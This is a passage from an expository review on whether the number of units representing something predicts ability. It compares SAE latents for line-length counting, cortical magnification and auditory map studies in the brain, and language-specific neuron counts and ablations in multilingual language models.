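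Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in real SAEs. If many latents covered one small manifold, neighbouring latents should have nearly identical directions. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined had such a neighbour. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 that did, but in the one they checked more closely, those latents never fired. In SAEs for an image classifier, a considerable share of latents had a very close neighbour, though these may just be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs tile manifolds.

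*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives a real example of several latents covering one range. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. A dictionary of 10 million latents, trained with a variant of an SAE that covers several layers, contained ten latents that together cover counts from 1 to 150. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most positions, two are active at once.

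The average activations for the 150 counts lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstruct this curve closely. We could therefore describe character count in the same model as one variable, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values. It has ten latents because it is a quantity with a wide range, so comparing that number with the single latent for a yes/no concept would not show which concept is more common in text.

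Latents for low counts cover narrower ranges than latents for high counts. Efficient coding would predict this, since every line passes through the low counts and only long lines reach the high ones. Gurnee and colleagues instead suggest that the arrangement is regular because the start of the line acts as a fixed point from which the ranges develop. They compare the widening ranges to how animals perceive larger numbers less precisely.

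Dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the runaway tiling Michaud and colleagues feared does not happen here. The result covers only one variable in one model, but it shows that the number of latents for a range can stay stable as a dictionary grows.

Some latents still split according to line width. Three were active about 20 to 45 characters into the line. One responded on lines of any width, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was almost full. A researcher would count one latent for that stretch of the line, or three if they included the more specialised ones. The extra two reflect the variety of line widths in the text and don't imply that those positions are more common than others.

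## What enlarged maps in the brain predict about ability

Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory of efficient coding predicts that animals discriminate most finely among the stimulus values encoded by the most neurons. If this were true in general, a large unit count would be evidence of ability. Sensory cortex is a good place to test this because much of it consists of maps, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring positions in the visual field or to tones of similar pitch. Researchers can measure how much of the visual map responds to each position and how well people see there. In animals, they can also enlarge part of a map and check whether performance improves.

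### Cortical magnification

*Cortical magnification* is the amount of cortex devoted to each unit of sensory space. For vision, researchers usually measure it in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They express it in millimetres of cortex per degree of visual angle (the full moon is about half a degree wide) or in square millimetres per square degree.

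Himmelberg, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the V1 map*, quote a standard formula by Horton and Hoyt for a point *E* degrees from the centre of gaze. The linear version is its square root:

$$M_{\text{area}} = \frac{300}{(E+0.75)^2}, \qquad M_{\text{linear}} = \frac{17.3}{E+0.75}$$

The formula gives these values:

| Degrees from centre of gaze | mm of cortex per degree | mm² of cortex per square degree |
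|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 23 | 533 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 40 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

About half of V1 serves the area within 12 degrees of the centre, which is less than 2% of the visual field.

Researchers measure magnification in living people with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. People in a scanner keep their eyes on the centre of a screen while a patterned bar sweeps across it. The timing of the response in each patch of cortex shows which part of the visual field that patch serves. The researchers add up the surface area of the patches that serve one region of the visual field, then divide by the size of the region. Because this measures cortical area, converting the result to a number of neurons requires assuming that every square millimetre contains about the same number. That assumption is more accurate within one person's V1 than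 between people.

### Acuity and contrast sensitivity

Acuity, the ability to see fine detail, declines steeply away from the centre of gaze, as cortical magnification does. Woertz, Wilk and colleagues (2020) review comparisons of the two in *The relationship between retinal cone density and cortical magnification in human albinism*. Early work compared magnification in monkeys with acuity in humans. Duncan and Boynton (2003) then measured both in the same people, found a similar match, and concluded that cortical magnification fundamentally limits human acuity.

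However, other features of the visual system also change between the centre and the edge, and any ability that declines towards the edge will correlate with magnification. Comparing positions at the same distance from the centre is more informative. Benson, Kupers and colleagues (2021) did this with brain scans of 163 people in *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance*. More cortex served positions to the left and right of the centre of gaze than positions above and below it, and more served positions below than above. In narrow wedges around these axes, the larger area was more than twice the smaller in both comparisons, a difference of about 80% of their average.

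People's vision is uneven in the same way. Benson and colleagues compared the cortical area for each position with acuity there, measured in a separate group by the finest stripes whose tilt people could still judge. The correlation between these group averages was 0.99. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the correlation doesn't show that someone with more cortex for a position sees better there than someone with less.

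Himmelberg, Winawer and Carrasco (2022), in *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity*, measured the surface area of primary visual cortex (V1) and contrast sensitivity in 29 people. Each person judged which way a faint striped patch was tilted when shown to the left of, to the right of, above or below the centre of gaze. The fainter the patch they could judge, the higher their contrast sensitivity. The part of V1 that serves the central 8 degrees of the visual field ranged from 832 to 1,776 mm² per hemisphere.

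People with a larger V1 tended to have higher contrast sensitivity, with a correlation of 0.47. This fell to 0.33 when the researchers divided the size of V1 by that of the whole cortex. They also compared sensitivity at each position in the visual field with the area of V1 that represents that position, and found a correlation of 0.60. This combines a correlation of 0.78 between positions in the same person with one of only 0.27 between people at the same position.

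People with relatively more of V1 devoted to the horizontal axis also saw relatively better along it, with a correlation of 0.60. For the difference between the lower and upper visual field, the correlation was −0.30 and not significant. Himmelberg and colleagues suggest this may be because the difference is smaller and scanners measure that part of the map less accurately.

### Why the relation is weaker between people

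The 2025 study found a similar pattern for magnification and preferred spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes that a patch of cortex responds to most. In 40 people, the correlation was 0.99 across distances from the centre of gaze, 0.88 around the visual field, and 0.41 between individuals.

The relation also differed in form. One cycle of the preferred pattern (a light stripe and a dark one) covered about 2.7 mm of cortex at every distance from the centre of the visual field, so magnification and preferred frequency were proportional. Magnification varied about twice as much as preferred frequency around the visual field, but about half as much across people.

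Himmelberg and colleagues give several reasons for the weaker correlation across people. The density of neurons differs more between people than within one person's V1, so area is a less accurate proxy for the number of neurons when comparing people. The figures for individuals also average over fewer measurements, which makes them noisier. Magnification also varied less across people, increasing by only about 50% from the person with the smallest V1 to the person with the largest, compared with more than 200% from the outermost to the innermost positions tested.

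A narrower range of areas can weaken the correlation between area and test score even if area has the same effect. Suppose other influences on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points. If differences in area produce a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation is $10/\sqrt{10^2+2^2}$, or 0.98. If area varies only a tenth as much, it produces a standard deviation of 1 point, and the correlation drops to $1/\sqrt{1^2+2^2}$, or 0.45. Similarly, even if a language model were reliably better at the concepts it encodes with more units, comparing the counts for French in two models could be a poor way to tell which is better at French.

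### Does the cortex add anything to the retina?

Magnification and acuity might correlate only because both depend on the eye. Cones, the light-sensitive cells for detailed vision, and ganglion cells, which carry the eye's signals to the brain, are both densest at the centre of the retina. If every ganglion cell had the same amount of cortex, a part of the visual field would have a large cortical area only because it had many ganglion cells, and its sharper vision could come from finer sampling in the eye.

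The 2025 study supports this view for distance from the centre. Himmelberg and colleagues estimate that each millimetre of V1 corresponds to about 18 ganglion cells everywhere between 2 and 9 degrees, even though magnification falls a lot over that range. They infer that most of this decline comes from the retina. But Benson and colleagues report that the decline is steeper in V1 than among ganglion cells. The two findings may be compatible, since the 2025 study left out the central 1.5 degrees, where magnification changes fastest.

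Woertz and colleagues measured magnification in people with albinism, who tend to have fewer cones at the centre of the retina. Outside the centre, average magnification was similar in five people with albinism and five without, though it varied more in those with albinism. It should have been lower in albinism if it simply followed cone density. Estimated ganglion-cell density predicted magnification better than cone density did. This makes sense because several cones in the periphery can share a ganglion cell, while cones at the centre have their own connections.

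Around the visual field, the retina cannot be the whole explanation. Benson and colleagues compared the unevenness at successive stages, again as a percentage of the average:

| Stage | Horizontal over vertical | Lower over upper visual field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cones | about 20% | zero or slightly negative |
| Ganglion cells for fine detail | up to 40% | up to about 20% |
| Visual cortex | 60–80% | about 40–100% |

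The unevenness therefore grows after the signals leave the eye, either in the cortex or at the relay station before it. In earlier simulations by members of the same group, differences in the density of cones and ganglion cells produced much smaller differences in performance than people show. So the cortex may also contribute to performance, but the evidence is still correlational.

A large representation need not reflect frequent exposure, either. Woertz and colleagues point out that people who have been blind from an early age still have a magnified central region in their visual cortex.

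### Enlarging the stimulus

If performance depends on the number of neurons a stimulus activates, a larger stimulus should make up for lower magnification. By Horton and Hoyt's formula, a patch 1 degree wide that is 2 degrees from the centre of gaze covers about 6.3 mm of V1. At 10 degrees, a patch would have to be 3.9 degrees wide to cover the same length. Virsu and Rovamo found that scaling stimuli in this way eliminated the decline in contrast sensitivity away from the centre, and concluded that the number of stimulated neurons in V1 determines whether people detect a pattern.

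This result doesn't separate the effect of the cortex from that of the retina, since a larger patch also stimulates more ganglion cells. Virsu and Rovamo based their magnification values on measurements of ganglion cells. Scaling by their formula also doesn't remove the differences around the visual field. Himmelberg and colleagues think values measured in the cortex might work better.

For some tasks, magnification is a poor guide to how much larger a stimulus should be in the periphery. Benson and colleagues list several abilities that don't decline with distance from the centre as acuity does: sensitivity to motion, the fastest flicker people can see, the ability to separate textures, and perceptual grouping. If one of these hardly declines, the enlargement that equalises contrast sensitivity would give the periphery an advantage. The same part of V1 can therefore predict performance well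 on one task and poorly on another.

### Animals with altered maps

Experiments that change a map can test whether its size matters. Most of them use the primary auditory cortex, where each site has a characteristic frequency, the frequency it is most sensitive to. Researchers measure the area with characteristic frequencies in a certain range. Irvine (2018), in *Auditory Perceptual Learning and Changes in the Conceptualization of Auditory Cortex*, warns that tones in that range also activate neurons outside this area. Which of these neurons respond depends on how loud the tone is.

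In the first of these experiments, Recanzone and colleagues (1993) trained monkeys to distinguish tones of slightly different frequencies. The monkeys improved, and the area for the trained frequencies was 7 to 9 times as large as in control animals, according to Irvine. *Modulation of auditory evoked responses to spectral and temporal changes* describes the same experiment but gives an increase of only 2 to 3 times. One monkey that had learned to detect rises in frequency got worse at detecting falls, and the researchers found no area for the frequencies used to test falls. One would expect this if the area for the trained frequencies had expanded into cortex that previously responded to neighbouring frequencies, and if both the gain and the loss of cortex affected performance.

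Polley and colleagues (2006) showed that changes in the map depend on the task as well as the sounds. They gave two groups of rats almost identical sounds but trained one group to recognise a particular frequency and the other a particular loudness. In the first group, the area for the target frequency roughly doubled and responses to loudness did not change. In the second, the area for the target loudness grew and responses to frequency did not change. How often each sound occurred cannot explain this difference.

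Other animals learned without any enlargement. Brown and colleagues (2004) trained cats to distinguish frequencies. The cats improved, but their area for the trained frequencies did not differ in size from that in untrained cats under any of three definitions, including one based on the exact tones and sound levels used in training. As these cats learned to detect rises in frequency, they also got better at detecting falls, unlike the monkey. Witte and Kipke (2005) recorded from cats during training and found that the number of neurons with characteristic frequencies in the trained range fell.

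Training changes more than the map, so an enlargement that accompanies learning need not cause the learning. In *Reorganization in Awake Rat Auditory Cortex by Local Microstimulation* (2001), Talwar and Gerstein enlarged the area for certain frequencies by stimulating the cortex electrically, without training the rats to discriminate. The rats did not get better at distinguishing these frequencies. *Cortical encoding of pitch* concludes that a larger area alone is not enough for this kind of learning. Irvine objects that electrical stimulation may enlarge a map by changing its circuits differently than training does, and that only the changes from training may be useful.

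Over-representation can even accompany worse performance. In *Early experience impairs perceptual discrimination* (2007), Han, Köver and colleagues raised rats hearing tones of a single frequency. The brain area representing frequencies near that tone grew, but the rats were worse than normal at telling these frequencies apart.

One possible explanation is that when many neurons come to prefer the same frequency, few of them have the steep slopes of their tuning curves there. Henderson and Serences's finding that an artificial network was less sensitive at vertical and horizontal orientations suggests this. Irvine also describes monkeys that learned to identify orientations very accurately without any increase in the share of neurons that preferred the trained orientation. The tuning changed in neurons that preferred nearby orientations, which carried the most information about the trained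 one.

### Expansion and renormalisation

Some of these conflicting results might come from measuring the map at different stages of learning. Reed and colleagues (2011) enlarged the area of rats' cortex that responds to a tone by playing the tone while stimulating the nucleus basalis, a structure deep in the brain that promotes changes in the cortex. The rats became better at telling frequencies apart, and they kept this skill after the map returned to its original state. Ordinary training produced the same pattern. Scientific American's *The Learning Brain Gets Bigger--Then Smaller* concludes that the difference between a skilled rat and an unskilled one is probably not "a difference in gross brain organization".

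Reed and colleagues proposed that the expansion is a temporary stage of learning. At first, more neurons respond to the sound, which allows useful changes in the connections between them. After these changes, the map can shrink back, or renormalise, without loss of ability. If this is right, an animal that is still learning could have more neurons responding to the sound than an expert has.

Takahashi, Yokota and Kanzaki (2013), in *Response Variance in Functional Maps*, found such a rise and fall in three groups of eight rats. One group was untrained. The other two had learned to poke their noses into a hole for food when they heard a 20-kHz tone, one group training for 4 days and the other for at least 20. The researchers found 838 sites that responded to tones in the untrained group, 965 after 4 days and 618 after 20 days or more. The count was highest at the stage when rats most often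 responded without a tone, and lowest when their performance had levelled off. However, the rats only had to recognise one tone, so the experiment did not measure fine discrimination.

To find out what the additional sites contributed, Takahashi and colleagues also calculated how much information each site's firing gave about a tone's frequency. The variation between sites increased as the map grew and decreased as it shrank, whereas it should have stayed the same if the larger map had simply contained more copies of the same response. They suggest that the early expansion produces a variety of circuits and that later training strengthens the most efficient ones.

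*Frequency Specific Optogenetic Stimulation of the Locus Coeruleus Induces Task-Relevant Plasticity* (2024) cites evidence that blocking changes to a map prevents learning of a new task, which would make the temporary expansion necessary in at least some cases. But Irvine points out that a temporary expansion doesn't fit every experiment. Brown and colleagues tested their cats at intervals during training and found steady improvement at untrained frequencies, which is hard to explain if those frequencies were temporarily losing cortex. Witte and Kipke recorded throughout training and saw no expansion. People who practise with one frequency also usually improve at others.

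The idea that enlarged maps store skills permanently has a more general problem. A map has a limited area, so if every new skill needed more of it, each would damage older ones. Yet animals and people learn many skills without forgetting earlier ones in this way.

### When a map changes its labels

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, criticise how researchers draw maps. Many use a winner-takes-all rule, labelling each piece of cortex only with whatever makes it respond most, so a small change in response strength can look like a large change in territory.

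Suppose that each of 100 sites responds to tone A with a strength of 10 and to tone B with a strength of 9. The map labels all 100 sites A. If training strengthens the responses to B by 20%, to 10.8, the map labels all 100 sites B, even though every site responds to both tones before and after training. Network Dissection has the same problem because it gives each unit only one label.

Makin and Krakauer describe an experiment on the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers, where each whisker has its own small region. After researchers destroyed the region for one whisker, neurons in neighbouring regions seemed to take over its function, but the number of neurons that responded to this whisker did not increase. Neurons that already responded to it became more responsive, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, which forced the mice to rely on it.

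They mainly dispute the claim that cortex can take on an entirely new function after an injury or the loss of a sense. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens existing connections, so their critique doesn't rule out the changes in trained animals. But under their account, a larger area on a map could reflect stronger responses from the same neurons, with no new ones. To tell whether responses grew stronger or new neurons joined in, researchers would have to report how strongly each site responded to every stimulus, before and after training.

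### When more cortex does predict finer discrimination

How much a larger area helps depends on what the additional neurons do. If the number of neurons for one part of the visual field doubles, their random variation is independent, and each neuron responds to as wide a range of positions as before, then every stimulus activates twice as many neurons. The Fisher information doubles, and the smallest detectable difference falls by about 29%. If the ranges also become half as wide, as in the theory of efficient coding, the smallest detectable difference falls by half. If the new neurons instead duplicate the existing ones, including their random variation, the smallest detectable difference stays the same.

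V1 seems to fit the case with narrower ranges. Himmelberg and colleagues cite evidence that people with a larger V1 have smaller receptive fields, the regions of the visual field to which a patch of cortex responds. This could explain why their V1 also tends to respond most strongly to finer patterns. *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex* (2016) reports that training similarly shifted neurons' strongest responses towards finer patterns. Woertz and colleagues mention evidence from people with amblyopia ("lazy eye") that acuity may depend more directly on the size of receptive fields than on magnification.

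*Neural Population Tuning Links Visual Cortical Anatomy to Human Visual Perception* (Song, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2015) measured the surface area and thickness of the neighbouring visual areas V1 and V2 in 20 people, and tested how small a difference in position each person could detect. People with a larger surface area had smaller receptive fields and detected smaller differences. Thicker cortex was associated with larger receptive fields and worse discrimination. If the volume of tissue determined performance, thicker cortex should have improved discrimination too.

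The task also has to depend on the property that the map represents finely. The area of V1 is more useful for predicting acuity and the detection of faint patterns than for predicting how well people see flicker or motion. Results differ even among similar tasks. Himmelberg and colleagues report that V1 size correlates with how well people distinguish orientations, but that an earlier study found no such correlation for distinguishing levels of contrast.

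Finally, later areas of the brain must use the signals, and they can get better at this without any change in the map. Irvine describes an experiment by Law and Gold (2008), who trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving patterns. The monkeys improved, but neurons in a motion-sensitive area responded just as they had before. Responses changed in a later area, which is involved in using sensory signals to reach a decision.

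## Counting language-specific neurons and testing them against performance

Researchers can test the link between unit counts and ability more directly in language models than in brains. They can check how every neuron responds to French or Japanese and give the model the same exam in each language. If a larger count indicated greater ability, the model should score higher in the languages with more neurons.

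### The entropy method

Most of these counts use the method of Tang and colleagues or a close variant. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through LLaMA-2 70B, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, they recorded $p_k$, the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron was active. They then rescaled the seven shares to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

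Entropy is low if a neuron's activity is concentrated in one or two languages. It reaches its maximum of ln 7, about 1.95, if the neuron is equally active in all seven. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 0.47. A neuron that is active on 95% of English tokens and 55% of tokens in every other language has an entropy of 1.92, close to the maximum, even though it is clearly more active on English.

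Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, they also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515. A neuron counts as French only if it is active on more than 51.5% of French tokens. A neuron can count for several languages, so the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500.

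The table shows these counts next to each language's share of the training data. The last two columns give GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 10, of the model's answers to open-ended questions before and after Tang and colleagues switched off that language's neurons. They did not report these ratings for English.

| Language | Share of training data | Neurons | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
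| English | 89.70% | 836 | – | – |
| French | 0.16% | 6,082 | 4.19 | 2.50 |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 5,153 | 4.30 | 2.46 |
| Spanish | 0.13% | 6,154 | 3.51 | 2.01 |
| Japanese | 0.10% | 5,216 | 2.86 | 1.84 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08% | 4,980 | 3.70 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 0.03% | 6,106 | 4.16 | 2.84 |

### Why English has the fewest neurons

Tang and colleagues speculate that English may need fewer neurons because it is dominant. A simpler explanation is that their method excludes most of the neurons that process English. If the model also uses those neurons for other languages, they have high entropy, so the method doesn't count them for any language. The model might then use more neurons for English than for any other language, but very few for English alone.

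There is good evidence that models use their English machinery to process other languages. Tang and colleagues shifted the model's internal representations of translated sentences all towards one language, and found them most alike when that language was English. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, decoded the activations at each layer of two other models into words. For questions in other languages, these words were mostly English in the middle layers and returned to the original language near the end.

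The pattern also appears in BLOOM, whose training data were much more balanced than those of models trained almost entirely on English, with 33.68% English and 1.39% Indonesian. Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer counts for a 7-billion-parameter version add up to 445 neurons for English, 653 for Chinese, 680 for French, 918 for Spanish, 551 for Vietnamese and 2,823 for Indonesian. Apart from Vietnamese, the larger a language's share of the training data, the fewer neurons it has, so treating a large count as a sign of training frequency would rank these languages almost exactly backwards.

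Excluding English, the number of language-specific neurons in LLaMA-2 is a poor indicator of how often a language appears in the training data. The training data contained about five times as much French as Indonesian, but the two languages have nearly the same number of neurons.

### Switching the neurons off

The neurons matter for producing text in their language. Switching off the French ones reduced the quality of French answers from 4.19 to 2.50, while switching off randomly chosen neurons left it at 4.22. But switching off the Spanish neurons reduced French quality almost as much, to 2.57, so the effect was not confined to one language.

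But languages with more neurons don't consistently have better answers. Of the six languages with ratings, Chinese has the best answers but the second-fewest neurons, and Spanish has the second-worst answers but the most neurons. The rank correlation between neuron count and answer quality is −0.2, which is close to zero, but six languages are too few to rule out a relation.

### More languages and other cut-offs

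Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied the entropy method to 21 languages in four newer models. They also varied the share of neurons kept from 1% to 5%. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the model's accuracy on Belebele. This multiple-choice reading test uses the same passages in every language, and guessing would give 25%.

| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% | Accuracy |
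|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 | 31.6% |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 | 77.9% |
| Japanese | 638 | 2,286 | 72.9% |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 | 54.2% |
| Korean | 556 | 1,484 | 76.7% |
| Afrikaans | 455 | 3,803 | 69.0% |
| Russian | 394 | 1,546 | 79.9% |
| French | 269 | 1,786 | 76.4% |
| English | 61 | 151 | 84.7% |

English has the fewest neurons at every cut-off in all four models, including two that Cohere built to be multilingual. The order of the other languages depends heavily on the cut-off. Maltese has slightly fewer neurons than Japanese at 1% but more than twice as many at 5%. Korean falls from sixth to twentieth of the 21 languages.

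Writing systems probably explain part of this. A strict cut-off admits only neurons that are nearly exclusive to a language or two, and languages with their own scripts have many of those. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex scripts need dedicated neurons, but distinctive characters may just be easier to tell apart, as with the Japanese text that produced so many selective units in a Persian model. A looser cut-off also admits neurons that several related languages share, which adds many neurons for languages such as Afrikaans and Danish but few for Korean. Even at 1%, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, more than two-thirds of the total for each.

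Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, also conclude that script and language family have more effect than training data on which neurons languages share. They found this even in a model adapted to Chinese, although the differences in overlap were very small.

*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) reports that Tang and colleagues found an equal number of language-specific neurons for every language except English. That is roughly true of LLaMA-2 70B, but in Llama 3.1 the non-English counts range from 269 to 1,492 at the same 1% cut-off.

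### Counts against benchmark scores

The tables in *Language Arithmetics* allow a direct comparison of neuron counts with ability. Across all 21 languages in Llama 3.1, the rank correlation between the number of neurons and Belebele accuracy is −0.54 at the 1% cut-off and −0.76 at 5%. The correlations stay negative without English, at −0.47 and −0.73. In Mistral-Nemo, another of the four models, they are −0.36 and −0.73 with English included.

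Languages with more specific neurons tend to have lower scores, the opposite of what we would expect if a higher count meant greater capability. More neurons need not cause worse performance. It is more likely that languages with little training data get worse results and also share less of the machinery that the model uses for everything else. The correlation is also too loose to judge a single language by. At the 1% cut-off, Chinese and Maltese have similar counts, but their accuracies differ by 24 percentage points. The 21 languages are also not all independent cases, because Swedish, Danish and Norwegian have similar counts and scores.

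In another experiment, Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 questions in English and switched off the neurons of one widely used language after another. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. At the 5% cut-off, English has the fewest neurons, and these three languages are among the next four. If a large count made a language more salient, the model should have switched to a language with many neurons, such as Tibetan or Maltese.

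### Choosing a language and being good at it

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, answer quality depended partly on whether the model kept to the right language. Without its Chinese neurons, LLaMA-2 mixed English phrases into its Chinese answers. The same kind of neurons seems to matter much less on a multiple-choice test, which doesn't require the model to write in the language.

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) tested this on LLaMA-2 7B. Switching off the English neurons selected by the entropy method left accuracy on an English exam at 45.8%. Switching off the Vietnamese ones slightly raised accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2% to 38.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons did more harm in both cases.

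Le and Li then selected equally large sets by a different rule. They traced the model's output backwards to estimate each neuron's contribution, and chose neurons whose contributions were unusually concentrated in a few examples from one language. Removing the English set lowered English accuracy to 34.8%, and removing the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%. The neurons were not exclusive to their language, because removing the English set also lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 28.1%. The rule did not work for Chinese, where removing random neurons did more harm. Sets of equal size had very different effects, so size can't explain the differences.

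Making the neurons more active gives a similar result. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) studied 18 languages in six models, setting each language's neurons to the highest average activation that any sentence in that language produced. In over 90% of cases, this made the correct answer in that language more likely relative to the same answer in the original language. But on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, amplifying a language's own neurons changed its average accuracy by only −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. Amplifying other languages' neurons usually lowered it, by up to 7 points on average.

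Their translation experiment shows most clearly that amplifying language-specific neurons can help a model choose a language without making it better at that language. When the instructions didn't name the target language, one model scored 0.3 out of 100 for translating English into French. Amplifying its French neurons raised the score to 25.0. When the instructions asked for French, the model already scored 30.5, and amplification lowered this by 1.4 points. Gurgurov and colleagues report larger gains on some tasks with a gentler intervention, so the two effects may not be completely separate.

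### A definition that favours English

Zhao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about English with a rule based on importance. They removed a neuron *N* and measured how much the output of its layer changed on a text *c*:

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{\setminus N}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

Here *h* is the layer's input for that text, $T(h)$ is its normal output, and $T_{\setminus N}(h)$ is its output without the neuron. A neuron counts for a language if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold on every text in a large collection. The rule does not exclude neurons that are also important for other languages.

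In two models, Vicuna and Mistral, English neurons overlapped relatively little with those of other languages, and Zhao and colleagues infer that English has a "predominant number" of neurons. They give no counts, and a small overlap alone doesn't establish this. The inference would hold if the shared neurons made up a smaller fraction of English neurons than of the other language's neurons. For example, if 60% of French neurons are also English neurons but only 20% of English neurons are also French neurons, there must be three times as many English neurons as French ones.

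The English collection was also larger, with 180,000 texts compared with 20,000 for Chinese. This should have lowered the English count, because a neuron has to reach the threshold on every text to be counted. A neuron that fell below the threshold at random on one text in 10,000 would have a 14% chance of being counted with 20,000 texts and almost no chance with 180,000.

The two definitions can rank languages in opposite orders. As a simplified example, suppose a model has 400 neurons that are active in both English and French. All 400 are important on every English text, but only 250 are important on every French text. Another 10 neurons are active only in English and 60 only in French, and each is important on every text in its language.

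| | English | French |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons that pass the importance rule | 410 | 310 |
| Neurons that pass the entropy rule | 10 | 60 |

The importance rule counts every neuron a language relies on, including those it shares with other languages, which the entropy rule leaves out. A language that is central to a model can therefore easily rank first under the importance rule and last under the entropy rule.

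The neurons that Zhao and colleagues found were important to performance and partly shared between languages. Switching off these neurons, about 0.13% of Vicuna's total, reduced its average score for summarising texts in four languages from 26.6 to 0.4, whereas switching off random neurons had no effect. When they switched off only the middle-layer neurons for languages other than English, average accuracy on a reading test in those languages fell from 53.9% to 38.6%. English accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 57.5% to 40.9%.

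### Neurons that a count for one language misses

The entropy method also misses some neurons that distinguish English from other languages. Neurons in Llama 3.1 can have slightly negative activations. If a neuron had one range of negative values for English and another for other languages, the method would record it as inactive for all of them.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full distributions of activations. For each pair of languages, it measures how much a neuron's two distributions overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). It then looks for neurons whose distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for the rest.

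In Llama 3.1 8B, this method selected 2,972 neurons for single languages, compared with 4,587 for Tang and colleagues' method and 1,814 for a later variant. To test the neurons, the researchers replaced each one's activation with its average in the other languages. Replacing the activations of the English neurons from the two older methods made no measurable difference to the model's predictions of English text. With the new method's English neurons, the model's average prediction error on Wikipedia text increased by 1.47, so the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell to less than a quarter of what it had been.

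Chinese shows the opposite problem. Of the neurons the new method associated with Chinese, 93.3% were also associated with at least one other language, most often Japanese. Replacing the activations of the neurons associated only with Chinese increased the error on Chinese text by just 0.01. Doing the same to 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese increased it by 1.24. A researcher who counted only single-language neurons would wrongly conclude that the model has almost no neurons important for Chinese, because the count would leave out those it also uses for Japanese.

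### Culture neurons and the idea of capacity

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) extended the entropy method to culture. They collected proverbs, survey answers, stories, etiquette rules and other material from six cultures, then selected the neurons with the lowest entropy across the cultures. On average, 56.7% of these culture neurons were not specific to the associated language. In Llama 3.1, switching off only those neurons did about three-quarters as much damage as switching off all the culture neurons.

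Differences between the texts may explain some of this separation. The researchers identified language neurons with Wikipedia articles and culture neurons with a mixture of other genres, so a neuron that responds to German dialogue could pass the test for German culture but fail the one for the German language. They also kept only the lowest 1% in each test, so a neuron near the cut-off could pass one and narrowly fail the other.

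Persian and Danish had more neurons than English for both language and culture. Namazifard and Galke interpret this as the models giving more capacity to under-represented languages. But the method leaves out capacity that a language shares with most of the others, and English probably relies mostly on shared capacity. The counts therefore show that Persian has more neurons largely to itself, but not that the model uses more of its capacity for Persian.

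Engineers have started using such counts to design models. *NeuronMoE* (2026) describes a method for adding languages to a model by giving it extra components, called experts, and uses neuron counts to decide how many each layer gets. The rationale is that a layer with 342 language-specific neurons needs more capacity for language than one with 7. This may work as a rule of thumb, because the counts show where in a network languages are handled separately. But a layer with 7 such neurons could be essential for every language if the languages all use the same neurons there.

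## Whether responding units drive behaviour

Le and Li's experiment with English neurons showed that units can pass a test for responding to a concept but matter little for performance. Researchers had already debated a similar result in image classifiers, where the units that respond most clearly to a concept are often not the ones the network depends on most.

### Selective units and important units

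Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network did on new images.

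In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) found a rank correlation of only 0.095 between units' selectivity and their importance in a network that reads handwritten digits. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett conclude that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

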